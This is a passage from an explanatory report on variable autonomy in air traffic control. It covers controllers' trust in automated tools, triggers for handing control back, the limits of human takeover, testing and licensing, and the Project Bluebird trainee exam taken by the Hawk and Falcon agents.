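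Inspection takes time, however. Cocchioni and colleagues write that in urgent situations controllers generally prefer any workable solution and may not want to study the reasons for it. Drawing partly on ARTIMATION, a related experiment with 11 professional and 10 student controllers, they consider detailed explanations more useful for planning tasks. Kent and colleagues similarly let controllers and instructors replay how Mallard detected and resolved each conflict after a training exercise, but think this much detail would be a burden during routine work. Controllers would then learn how much to trust the system mostly between shifts.

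### How controllers come to trust a tool

Controllers in British operations rooms already depend on tools they know are imperfect. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers. One recalled a tool that showed so many possible conflicts that the skill lay in weeding out the false ones, which were at least half. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned from its past errors where to be careful.

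Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours". They argue that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers know where it is weak. Suppose two tools are each right 90% of the time, but one fails only when aircraft are climbing and the other fails unpredictably. Controllers can rely on the first for level traffic, but have to check the second every time. The tools should therefore have different amounts of authority, even though their average reliability is the same.

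Controllers learn when to trust a tool from experience, from colleagues and from knowing how it works. When in doubt, they compare it with their other tools, and they are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. They do much of this learning within their watch, the group of staff who work the same shift pattern. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment, so trust may vary between groups as well as individuals.

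The 2026 fieldwork found that trust in colleagues works similarly. A controller working with a familiar, experienced colleague may use shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken. With someone newly qualified, the same controller is more explicit and formal. Trust affects how closely the two coordinate, but the new colleague still has full authority over their sector, because that authority depends on their validation.

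In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two software agents control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and plans one clearance at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both agents' displays showed which other aircraft had influenced a decision, and Falcon's also showed its plans.

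The controllers used these displays to find faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed the gap shrinks by only one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers thought Hawk was being far too cautious. They also could not understand why it kept steering a flight that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's fuller plans were useful but harder to interpret. One controller said they became more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

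These findings are preliminary, but they show that trust and safety can differ. Procter and colleagues note that an agent can be safe and transparent and still not win trust, because its work falls short of controllers' professional standards. A trigger based on trust would withhold authority from a clumsy but safe agent. It might also give authority to an elegant agent with a rare and dangerous fault that nobody has seen yet.

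### When luck raises authority

If an automated system gains authority as trust in it grows, and trust grows with uneventful experience, then the system can gain authority simply because a rare fault happens not to have occurred yet.

Suppose a centre moves its software from level 5 to level 6 when controllers trust it enough, which happens after 200 clearances in a row without a visible mistake. If the software gives a dangerous clearance once in every 500, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing. Software that is ten times safer has a 96% chance, so the rule favours it, but not by much.

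Quiet traffic makes this worse because a bad clearance may do no harm if no other aircraft is near. If only one dangerous clearance in 20 has a visible effect at night, the less safe software has a 98% chance of passing. It could gain authority on quiet nights and then use it on a busy morning. Testing would have to determine how much failure-free operation proves a system safe, but 200 clearances in quiet traffic are clearly not enough.

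The new authority then affects the evidence for trust, because at level 6 some mistakes that the controller would have caught at level 5 go unnoticed. Trust keeps growing because the controller sees fewer mistakes. The first Delft experiment makes this plausible, since all six controllers paid less attention to the computer's flights. Graduated authority, as the National Research Council's committee described it, reduces supervision on purpose.

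The process can also run in reverse. One visible mistake lowers trust, the software loses authority, and controllers then have fewer chances to see that its developers have fixed the fault. Two watches with identical software could end up at different levels only because one of them saw a mistake in the first week.

The amount of trust that people require may change. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests and describes how changing conditions affected both trust and the thresholds at which it influenced behaviour. Changing conditions would also make it difficult for an air traffic control centre to rely on a threshold fixed in advance.

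The luck argument depends on controllers counting only serious mistakes, and the British studies suggest that they notice much more. They judge whether a plan came early enough, whether a turn was necessary and whether the software picked out the right aircraft. If one agent gives a clumsy clearance once in every 20 and another once in every 200, an attentive controller who watches 200 clearances from each would expect to see about ten clumsy ones from the first and one from the second, a useful difference that luck is unlikely to hide.

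This reply holds only while controllers keep watching, and only if the clumsy agents are also the dangerous ones. Hawk was too cautious, which made it clumsy but not dangerous, and another agent could work smoothly and still be dangerous. Experience is therefore good evidence of how well an agent usually works but weak evidence about its rare failures, which matter most when nobody is checking each clearance.

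### Trust as a slow limit

Trust could have a slower role. A centre could review every few months how much authority the software may have for each function, and trust would help set that limit. Traffic, pending tasks and the controller's condition would determine the level within the limit from minute to minute. If the level in use is always the lowest of three values, the rule is:

Level in use = min(level that tests support, level that controllers trust, level that the situation calls for)

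Suppose tests support level 6 for flights that cross the sector at a constant altitude, but controllers trust the software only up to level 5. Even when a traffic peak warrants level 6, the software stays at level 5. For climbing flights, tests might support only level 4, and the software would stay at level 4 no matter how much controllers trusted it.

A review largely solves the measurement problem because it allows time for questionnaires, discussions within each watch and simulator sessions with planted faults. Reviewers can also set separate limits for each function, which fits how controllers already think about their tools.

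Changing the limit slowly does not remove the effect of luck, however. If trust alone could raise the limit, three lucky months would raise it, and the fast triggers would transfer the extra authority to the automation at the next traffic peak, when controllers have the least time to catch a mistake. The rule above avoids this because trust can only lower the level, and raising it beyond what existing tests support would require new ones.

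The drawback is that good software may be underused because controllers distrust it. This seems acceptable, because controllers who distrust software at level 6 would probably watch every countdown and veto often, which would remove much of the benefit, and training or better explanations can reduce unjustified distrust over time. After a serious mistake, the centre should lower the limit immediately, even if controllers still trust the software.

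If each controller's trust set a personal limit on the level of autonomy, the level could change whenever one controller relieved another. A controller with a limit of 4 might take over from one with a limit of 6 just as the software was about to resolve two conflicts on its own. The incoming controller would then have to decide on both while still learning the traffic. A common limit for the sector avoids this, provided that each controller can choose a lower level once they have settled in.

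Controllers who can choose which flights to delegate do not need anyone to measure their distrust, because they can keep the rest. Measurement is more useful for finding overtrust, since a controller who trusts the software too much sees no reason to lower its level of autonomy. Planting faults in a simulator could reveal overtrust, and the first remedy would be to show controllers which faults they missed.

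## When the machine reaches its limits: handing control back in time

When the machine can no longer do its share of the work, authority has to return to the controller, whether or not the controller is ready. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, describe a level of automation at which the machine involves a person only when it needs to, for instance because its measured performance has dropped below a set threshold. This is safe only if the machine detects the problem early enough for a person to solve it.

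### How software can tell that it should stop

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers designed it to work and have shown that it works. For a computer that manages level flights, the domain might exclude thunderstorms, aircraft without a data link and traffic of more than 20 aircraft at once. Software can check for these conditions using the weather radar and the flight list.

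Limits can also apply to the machine's solutions. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen Separation Assurance* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes a NASA simulation in which the automation sent its own clearances by data link. It could do so only within set limits of about 90 seconds of delay, a 60-degree turn, 2,200 feet of altitude change or 200 knots of speed change. If a conflict needed a bigger intervention, the automation passed it to the controller.

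A list of conditions covers only the situations its designers anticipated. The National Research Council's 1998 panel cites an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in June 1994. To level off smoothly, the autopilot had calculated a fixed table of vertical speeds from the conditions at that moment. The flight included a simulated engine failure, and the autopilot kept following the table as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and went out of control.

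Low confidence is a second trigger. Software can estimate its confidence by testing a solution on many simulated futures, much as Mallard does with shifting winds and slow pilots. It might send a turn that keeps two aircraft apart in 99 out of 100 futures, but refer one that works in only 90 to the controller. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is. If no simulated pilot ever turns the wrong way, the estimate will be too high for every turn.

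Missing or degraded data is often easier to detect, because software can check whether position reports have stopped or whether two sensors disagree. The 1998 panel distinguished abrupt, intermittent and gradual failures. An abrupt failure, such as a power cut, leaves little time to prepare, but everyone notices it. An intermittent fault may have disappeared by the time someone tries to confirm it. A gradual failure, such as a radar slowly losing resolution, may never seem wrong at any one moment.

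The fourth trigger is disagreement with an independent monitor, a second program that checks the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 participants. One form of automation resolved conflicts, another only highlighted conflicts and near misses, and some participants had both. The automation failed once. When the resolving software failed but the highlighting still worked, participants with both detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those with only the resolving software, and were 8 percentage points less likely to miss it.

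When both forms failed together, the share of participants who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than with the resolving software alone. Participants had apparently come to rely on the highlighting to show them where to look. Adding a second aid can therefore make people worse at catching a failure that affects both.

A monitor is more useful when it fails independently of the main software. Suppose the main software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 conflicts and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets past both once in 100,000 conflicts. But if half of the main software's errors come from a wind forecast that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, a dangerous error gets past both about once in 2,000 conflicts. A better monitor that uses the same forecast would barely reduce that rate.

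### Why undetected failure is the hard case

None of these triggers fires when the machine is wrong but passes all its checks. The Delft computer that brought the Amsterdam arrivals down too late had good data and ordinary traffic, so there was no reason for its confidence to be low. The navigation system of the *Royal Majesty* also failed silently, because of a sensor problem. In such cases only a person can catch the error, and that person has had little reason to check.

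Designers can make the checks more sensitive, but false alarms then become a problem. The National Research Council's panel cites a calculation for a warning system that catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5.9% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 situations include 100 hazards. The system catches practically all of them but also gives about 5,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 60 is genuine.

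If each alarm returned a flight to the controller, 59 out of 60 transfers would be unnecessary, and the controller would soon stop treating them as urgent. Pilots reacted this way to early versions of TCAS and the ground proximity warning system because both gave so many false alarms. To make half the alarms genuine in this example, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5.9% to 0.1% without missing more hazards.

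A less disruptive first response would help. A weak warning could trigger another automatic check or stop the machine from accepting new flights, and flights would return to the controller only if a fault were confirmed. These steps take time, so they suit a doubtful forecast for ten minutes ahead better than a conflict two minutes away.

No one can list all possible failures in advance. The panel mentions a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control with a digger, and doubts that any analyst would have predicted it. It recommends using reliability calculations to identify which failures matter most, but treating the exact totals from those calculations with extreme caution.

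### When an unmanned aircraft loses its link

Authority can also move to a machine because no person can exercise it. The pilot of an unmanned aircraft controls it from the ground over a command link. If the link fails, the aircraft has to fly safely by itself, so Sakakeeny and colleagues treat it as autonomous by necessity. The aircraft may be no more capable than it was before the failure, and the pilot can't refuse the transfer, so it must take off with everything it needs to fly without the link.

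A break in the link is easy to detect because messages stop arriving, but it is harder to know whether the break will last two seconds or twenty minutes. If the aircraft takes over at once, control may switch back and forth on a poor link, but if it waits, nobody is in control in the meantime. CODA's dwell times involve the same trade-off.

The problem grows when one pilot manages several aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a pilot near Fort Worth with four: one has just taken off, one is approaching the busy airspace around Dallas, one is taxiing at Waco, and one is joining the traffic at a small airport without a tower. Each may use a different kind of link, so the pilot has up to four links to watch. If one fails, the pilot has to deal with it while managing the other three aircraft.

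The air traffic controller may also lose contact with the pilot. In the researchers' starting arrangement, the pilot speaks to the controller through the aircraft's radio, so a lost link can cut off both commands to the aircraft and discussion of what it will do next. They suggest direct communication between pilot and controller as a remedy.

When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, the controller cannot steer it but can move other traffic out of its way if its behaviour is predictable. The aircraft should therefore follow a route the controller already knows, even if its software finds a shorter one. At close range, it has to avoid other traffic itself because the controller has no time to clear the way. So Sakakeeny and colleagues assign responsibility for separation based on how soon a loss of separation could occur, how many aircraft each pilot has, and whether the link works.

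There also needs to be a rule for when the link is restored. If the pilot starts sending commands while the aircraft is still following its emergency route, the controller may not know which plan applies. The rule could require the pilot to report and the controller to acknowledge, as they do at the end of a TCAS manoeuvre.

### Asking a question instead of handing over the flight

At many limits, the machine can keep control of a flight and may only need the controller to make one decision that it isn't authorized to make. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a design for such cases in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, and later renamed it the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. In this design, the machine resolves conflicts, while the controller sets goals, plans further ahead and coordinates with other sectors. When the machine reaches a limit, it consults the controller in four phases.

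1. **Identifying the need.** Flight SAS123 will pass too close behind KLM456 at the same level. The most efficient solution is a slight right turn, but this takes SAS123 too near the next sector. A typical rule keeps aircraft 2.5 miles from the boundary, half the normal separation. The machine has no authority to arrange an exception.
2. **Evaluating whether, when and how to ask.** The machine calculates the last moment at which it can use an answer. It subtracts a fixed minimum time for the controller to think, which gives the latest moment to ask. An adjustable horizon sets the earliest. Between the two, the machine looks for a moment when the controller isn't busy, using eye tracking or the controller's recent inputs.
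3. **Perception and response.** The controller reads the question, calls the neighbouring sector if the exception seems worthwhile, and answers.
4. **Implementation.** If the answer is yes, the machine turns SAS123 right. Otherwise it turns the flight left, which is safe but longer.

If the machine asks whether to turn left or right, the controller has to work out what each turn would do. Nylin and colleagues prefer a question about the exception itself, such as whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 miles closer to the next sector than the rule allows, given that there is no conflicting traffic there. The controller then only has to decide whether to allow the exception, which the machine cannot do.

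If the machine finds no suitable moment to ask, it uses the left turn. A missed question adds only a few miles, so silence is harmless, unlike silence during a veto window. This pattern works well for any delegated task that has a safe second-best solution.

Nylin and colleagues limit the design to non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. Their evidence is one scripted scenario played on a simulator, because automation this capable did not exist. They analysed the steps on paper and did not measure how controllers responded. The first phase begins only if the machine detects that it has reached a limit, so controllers would still need to watch for problems it misses, although Nylin and colleagues argue that they would no longer need to monitor it for signs of trouble.

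### How much time a controller has

Suppose the machine hands a conflict back to the controller when two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same level. Each flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, so the gap between them closes at 16 miles a minute. If they are 64 miles apart, they will meet in four minutes.

The controller wants to turn one aircraft by 30 degrees and keep the two at least 5 miles apart. Because their speeds are equal, the turn changes the direction of one aircraft's path relative to the other by half as much, 15 degrees. If *d* is the distance between them when the turn takes effect, they will pass at

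*d* × sin 15° = 0.259 × *d*

This is 5 miles when *d* is about 19 miles. The aircraft cover the 45 miles from 64 to 19 in about 2.8 minutes.

The pilot and the aircraft need some of that time. This estimate allows 20 seconds for the controller to give the instruction and for the pilot to repeat it and start the turn. At a 25-degree bank, the turn takes about 28 seconds, but only about half of that is lost because the aircraft already moves sideways as it turns. Together these take roughly 35 seconds, and the controller has the rest to notice the problem, understand it and choose the turn.

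| Distance when the machine hands over | Time until the turn must take effect | Time left for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 64 miles | 168 seconds | 133 seconds |
| 48 miles | 108 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 32 miles | 48 seconds | 13 seconds |

Halving the distance cuts the controller's time by nine tenths, because the pilot and the aircraft always need the same 35 seconds. At 32 miles, a 15-second veto window before the handover would take all the available time.

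The example leaves out wind, forecast errors and other traffic, and assumes a free radio frequency and a pilot who turns the right way the first time. But head-on conflicts at the same level are unusual, since aircraft flying in opposite directions normally use different levels, and aircraft on crossing or parallel paths often approach each other much more slowly. The controller may also have better options. If both aircraft turn right by 30 degrees, the turns can take effect when they are as little as 10 miles apart. A climb of 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds and must begin while the aircraft are still about 16 miles apart, if the level above is free.

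*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, provides the best available measurement of the controller's share. In May 2015, eight retired American controllers each managed a simulated sector with up to 18 or 22 aircraft. In one condition, the radar display showed no traffic until software detected a conflict. All the aircraft then appeared, with the conflicting ones highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. In the other, the controllers watched the traffic throughout and detected the conflicts themselves.

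The controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds in 49% of cases when the traffic had been hidden, and in 59% when they had been watching it. Conflicts with a climbing or descending aircraft took longer to solve, and the figures fell to 36% when the traffic had been hidden and 43% when they had been watching. The controllers who had been watching also fitted their solutions into a larger plan, sometimes waiting on purpose, while those who saw the traffic suddenly tended to fix the immediate conflict.

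The true gap may be smaller. After a blackout, the aircraft labels could overlap, and the controllers may have had to tidy them first. In the other condition, timing began when the controller pressed a key to report a conflict, so a late key press would make the solution seem faster. A real display would not hide all traffic, either. But the experiment does give an idea of how much longer controllers take when they have not been watching the traffic.

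For a single conflict, 133 seconds looks sufficient at 64 miles, but at 32 miles most of these controllers would probably have been too late. A designer also shouldn't base the handover on the typical response, because if the machine allowed exactly 30 seconds, about half of the solutions after a blackout would have missed the deadline. The National Research Council's panel likewise warned that median and worst-case response times can lead to very different policies.

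A machine that can still work should therefore compare the time left with the time a slow controller needs, and hand over only if there is enough. Cabrall and colleagues' simulation used a similar sequence. The display could show a conflict ten minutes ahead, and the automation could send its own solution from eight minutes, which gave the controller up to two minutes to act first. Within three minutes of a loss of separation, a separate, more tactical program could suggest a turn. Within two minutes, that program could send the turn itself, so authority passed to it rather than to the controller.

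### What happens to people who take over

Apart from the question of time, automation affects how well a person can take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in 1983. As Nylin and colleagues recount them, the person's job shifts from doing the work to watching a machine do it, which people do poorly. To take over, they have to understand both the situation and what the machine has already done about it, which can take longer than doing the task themselves from the start. They also need skills they have had little chance to practise while the machine did the work.

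Controllers are less likely to notice a tool's failures as it becomes more reliable. A controller expects and looks for failures in a tool that fails once a week, but will probably be looking elsewhere when a tool fails once in five years. In experiments in 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures of highly and consistently reliable automation less well than when they worked manually. The effect was greatest when people had several tasks to do, as controllers usually have.

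In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied people making navigation decisions with the help of an expert system that later failed. After the failure, people decided more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with poorer situation awareness. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was passive processing of information. The National Research Council's panel concluded from this and other research that people are less likely to notice changes when another agent makes them. Showing the controller what the automation is doing is therefore necessary but not enough, because people seem to need to make active choices to remember a system's state.

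Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar pattern in air traffic tasks. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, they gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in simulated airspace where pilots had more freedom over their routes. With a reliable aid, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. In a second experiment with an inaccurate aid, they detected one particular conflict better when working manually. Since the participants were experienced, the problem isn't confined to students new to the task.

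Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. General Aviation News (2009) reports that after the automation failed, people who had used more automation were less able to detect collisions. In the second Australian experiment on trust, students with the fuller automation were slower to step in.

Griffiths and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally reduced workload and improved routine performance, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. There are exceptions, plausibly because, as the 1998 panel explained, a tool that integrates information clearly or frees a swamped controller to look around can improve awareness. The losses are therefore a strong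 tendency, but designers can reduce them, especially by leaving some of the decisions to the controller.

Failures are more frequent in all of these experiments than they would be in a control centre. Participants may meet a fault after an hour, whereas a real controller might wait years. The results probably understate how surprised a controller would be, although professionals have procedures, colleagues and recurrent training that student participants lack.

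### When nobody can take all the traffic back

The National Research Council's panel combined these human limits with traffic levels in a model that compares the time a team needs to make the airspace safe after a failure with the time available before aircraft get too close. The difference between the two is the safety margin. More automation tends to lengthen the time needed, because controllers lose awareness and skill. It can also shorten the time available, because centres may use automation to fit more aircraft into the same airspace. The panel's curves were hypothetical, but the logic holds. A radar failure that may be a nuisance at 3 a.m. could leave no margin at rush hour.

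Suppose a sector holds 15 aircraft and each takes 15 minutes to cross it, so 60 enter every hour. If each needs 30 seconds of routine attention, the controller has 30 minutes of routine work an hour. Resolving 10 conflicts an hour, at one minute each, brings the total to 40 minutes. Automation then lets the centre double the traffic to 30 aircraft at a time. Routine work doubles to 60 minutes. The number of possible pairs of aircraft rises from 105 to 435, so conflicts rise to about 41 an hour if they grow in proportion. Without the automation, one controller would now have about 101 minutes of work every hour.

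Adding a second controller helps less than this sum suggests, because the two would share one radio frequency and neither would know the traffic well. Splitting the sector gives each controller fewer aircraft but takes time to arrange.

Dense traffic also leaves fewer solutions. In the head-on example, a 30-degree turn moves the aircraft sideways at 4 miles a minute. If another flight is on a parallel course 6 miles to that side, the turn breaks the 5-mile minimum after 15 seconds. With traffic on both sides and the levels above and below occupied, the controller may have no single safe instruction to give, however quickly they react. If each conflict takes 50 seconds to understand and solve, a controller who receives three at once at 64 miles will solve only two in 133 seconds.

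A NASA simulation by Cabrall and colleagues gives some idea of normal work at this density. It covered five high-altitude sectors from the Cleveland centre, with about twice the usual 13 to 17 aircraft and peaks of well over 30. Five FAA managers with current radar qualifications worked as controllers through six 40-minute runs. They met their safety and capacity goals, some by intervening often and others by leaving most of the work to the automation. They could also stop the automation from sending conflict solutions to chosen aircraft. That block lasted until they lifted it or the flight passed to the next controller, so a forgotten block did not stay with an aircraft for the rest of its flight.

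In this arrangement, controllers dealt with the individual conflicts the machine handed back while it managed the rest. The results are good evidence that people can handle exceptions at twice the traffic, but they don't show that the same people could take back 30 aircraft together. American planners seem to have accepted this, since the plan behind NASA's work called for backup modes that do not depend entirely on people.

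One fallback is to stop more aircraft from entering the sector. If 30 flights are spread evenly across it, half will have left after 7.5 minutes, and a controller could manage the remaining 15 in normal conditions. Something has to keep the aircraft apart until then. If conflicts fall with the square of the traffic, about three new ones will arise in that time, on top of any that were pending when the automation failed. Neighbouring sectors also need room to hold or divert the flights they can no longer send on.

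A second, simpler program could cover this gap. It would only need to keep aircraft apart while the sector empties, even if that meant longer routes or refusing some pilots' requests. It should use different software and, where possible, different data and power, or the fault that stops the main system may stop it too. Collision avoidance equipment aboard the aircraft remains a last resort, but it acts only when aircraft are already close to each other, and it cannot restore an orderly flow.

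Alternatively, the centre can cap traffic at what its available controllers could recover by hand, allowing for a slow response and some loss of skill. This keeps people as a real fallback but gives up much of the extra capacity for which the centre may have bought the automation. If it lets traffic rise above the cap, the backup program has to be in place first, and staff can rehearse the 7.5 minutes in a simulator with the main system switched off.

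## Testing and licensing a system whose autonomy varies

A system with a fixed level of automation needs testing only at that level. If the level can change, a fault may appear only when the software and the controller swap roles. Testers therefore have to cover every level, every change between levels and every trigger for a change, with a controller taking part.

### How the number of tests grows

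Suppose a test team has 20 traffic scenarios for software that resolves conflicts. If the software always works at level 5, the team runs each scenario with a fresh controller, a tired one and one busy on the radio, for a total of 60 runs.

Suppose the software can move between levels 4, 5 and 6. It can switch from each level to either of the other two, so there are six possible changes. Each change has a trigger, which the team should test just below, exactly at and just above its threshold.

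| Runs needed | Fixed at level 5 | Varying between 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each level in 20 scenarios | 20 | 60 |
| Each change, at three trigger values, in 20 scenarios | 0 | 360 |
| Total for one controller condition | 20 | 420 |
| Total for three controller conditions | 60 | 1,260 |

The variable version needs 21 times as many runs. Kistan and colleagues also want testers to repeat each scenario, because this kind of software may respond differently to the same input. Doing each of the 1,260 runs ten times, at half an hour each time, would take 6,300 hours, or about four working years for one controller.

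Software tested on its own can complete these hours much faster. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre. It runs at up to 200 times real time, so it could complete the 6,300 hours in about 32. But no controller can supervise traffic at that speed, so tests of the controller and software together remain slow.

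The count also grows quickly if each stage of the task has its own level of autonomy. With four stages and three levels per stage, there are 81 combinations, and 432 ways to move one stage up or down by one level.

Testing each level separately would miss some faults that arise when the level changes. Suppose the software is at level 6 and has announced a turn, with ten seconds left in the veto window, when a trigger lowers it to level 5. The software might still send the turn when the countdown ends, hold it for the controller's approval, or drop it. The controller may expect one of these and get another, even if both levels work correctly on their own.

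The assistant can also be in different modes for the same traffic, depending on what happened earlier. In the worked example of CODA's rule, a score of 1.6 keeps the assistant in Proactive-Light if it is already there but doesn't move it there from Manual. Testers therefore have to run sequences of traffic.

Designers can reduce the testing by letting the software move only one level at a time, which cuts the six changes to four and the 1,260 runs to 900. A computer can also check a trigger rule by itself in every state, as with CODA's 729 states, which leaves the expensive runs for the changes that demand the most from the controller. Returning conflicts to a tired controller in heavy traffic deserves more of those runs than taking over routine messages at night.

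Kistan and colleagues argue that formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of software, cannot verify correct behaviour in every situation an autonomous system might meet. They recommend the approach of self-driving car makers, who automatically generate large numbers of realistic scenarios, including boundary cases such as changes of state. Pepper and colleagues consider even this kind of automated testing insufficient because it does not capture the situational judgements of trained controllers.

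Kistan's group ran into this problem in its work on displays that adapt to the controller's condition. The researchers had originally considered a technique that combines neural networks with fuzzy logic. After reviewing the test plan, they added state charts, which specify the possible states and the moves between them, to govern adaptation during operations. They did so because a system that modified its own behaviour during a shift, perhaps beyond its specification, would raise safety concerns.

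### A licence instead of a certificate

Manufacturers usually get a certificate for a type of equipment once, before it enters service. For systems that learn, Kistan and colleagues propose something closer to a controller's licence. Each installation would undergo regular field tests, because two copies of the same software could learn different things in different centres. Testers would examine it together with the controllers who use it, and a new installation would start with a probationary period. The regulator would define how much an installation's behaviour may vary.

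Their argument draws on an article in the *Journal of Air Traffic Control* in which Nedelescu accepts surprising solutions from an autonomous machine but not surprising outcomes. In the same traffic, the software might turn BAW123 one day and AEU666 the next. An examiner could accept both solutions if each keeps the aircraft safely apart, but a test that allows only one correct answer would fail at least one of them.

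Testing controllers and software together is the best part of the proposal. It could reveal whether controllers have come to trust the software too much, which no test of the software alone can do.

The comparison with a human licence has weaknesses, though. An examiner can infer a lot from a few exercises about how a trainee will handle others, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. Software might pass the same exercises with a method that fails in traffic a human would find easy. A fault in shared software can also appear in every sector at once, whereas a controller's bad habit affects only the sectors where that controller works.

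The most serious objection is that the software can change between tests. If it updates itself daily and the centre retests it every six months, about 180 untested versions will control traffic in between. The centre could test each version before using it, but then the software would no longer be learning on the job, which was why a licence seemed necessary.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts Europe's aviation safety rules, has so far avoided this problem by limiting its March 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers have "frozen" by the time of approval. According to the guidance, European regulations adopted in 2023 provide for the certification or declaration of air traffic equipment. These regulations narrow part of the gap that Kistan and colleagues described in 2018, when ground systems did not need the formal certification that aircraft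 equipment did.

CODA's fixed thresholds show that variable autonomy doesn't require software that learns during operations. Regular retesting would still be useful, because controllers come to trust the software more and get out of practice, and traffic and airspace change. It therefore seems best to test and certify each frozen version as a product before use, then license that version together with the sector and its controllers, and retest the combination at set intervals.

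### Two software agents take a trainee exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried the first step of such a licence. In its Machine Basic Training, software agents take an adapted version of the exam for new British controllers. Carvell and colleagues developed the training through a year of workshops with controllers and instructors.

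The human course lasts five months and combines classroom teaching with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, where trainees speak to people playing the pilots. Its content follows requirements from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, and 39 of its objectives can be assessed in practical exercises. The team left out communication and human factors for the agents, which send their instructions through software instead of speaking. It also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent has to meet them but doesn't negotiate them.

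Agents can practise on the training exercises any number of times, but they do not see the exam exercises in advance. An exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each one, grades every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needs a satisfactory mark in every competency.

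Grades are useful only if different instructors give similar ones. To check this, the researchers replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes, some controlled by human trainees and others by agents. At least seven instructors scored each scenario independently. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Kendall's W, a closely related measure of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both were clearly higher than for randomly shuffled scores.

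The agreement between instructors, at 0.59, is closer to moderate, though Carvell and colleagues call it strong. Another instructor could easily have given the same run a different grade, which is a good reason to have an assessor weigh three written reports. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people, so unfamiliar machine behaviour did not seem to make grading harder.

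The rule-based Hawk and the plan-optimising Falcon both took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

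Falcon did well on coordination because its designers had made the agreed exit level a constraint on every plan. Hawk missed three exit levels in January, one of them by so much that it affected two other sectors. Its developers changed its priorities and made it look for conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

This improvement shows how useful written feedback can be to developers, but it may be partly specific to the exam. The researchers describe a single set of three exam exercises, and a hidden test becomes less informative once developers have read detailed comments on how their agent failed it. A licensing authority would therefore need a large supply of fresh exercises.

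Both agents failed on safety, even though neither lost separation. NATS teaches its trainees that clearances must *ensure* separation even without further instructions. Suppose BAW123 needs to climb through AEU666's level and the software predicts that they will pass 7 miles apart. An agent that approves the climb on this basis will usually be right, but if the wind changes or BAW123 climbs slowly, safety depends on the agent noticing and stepping in. A trainee should put the two aircraft on headings that keep them apart before approving the climb.

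The assessor noted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one in which it issued an unsafe clearance and applied headings only afterwards. Falcon also failed to ensure safety in several situations. A single perceived safety error can severely lower a trainee's or an agent's grade.

This standard is especially important when autonomy varies, because an agent may return a flight to the controller in the middle of a manoeuvre. Fail-safe clearances keep the aircraft apart while the controller assesses the situation, but clearances that depend on the agent's next correction become dangerous as soon as the agent stops.

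The exam did not test such a handover, because each agent controlled its sector alone, with no controller to supervise it or take over. The exam also represents an early stage of training, and Pepper and colleagues leave rare events such as radio failures and intrusions into the airspace to future work. Their simulator does let people control the neighbouring sectors while an agent works. A useful next exam would stop the agent without warning and grade both the traffic it leaves behind and how well a controller takes over.

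These grades come from two 2025 prototypes, neither of which learned how to control traffic from data, so they are weak evidence of how newer kinds of agent would perform. Carvell and colleagues plan to test other agents, including Mallard, when they are mature. The simulator also supports reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over thousands of simulated hours. An agent trained this way might do better than Hawk, but its developers would find it harder to turn an assessor's comment into a specific correction, because there would be no rule to rewrite.

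### EASA's levels and the division of tasks

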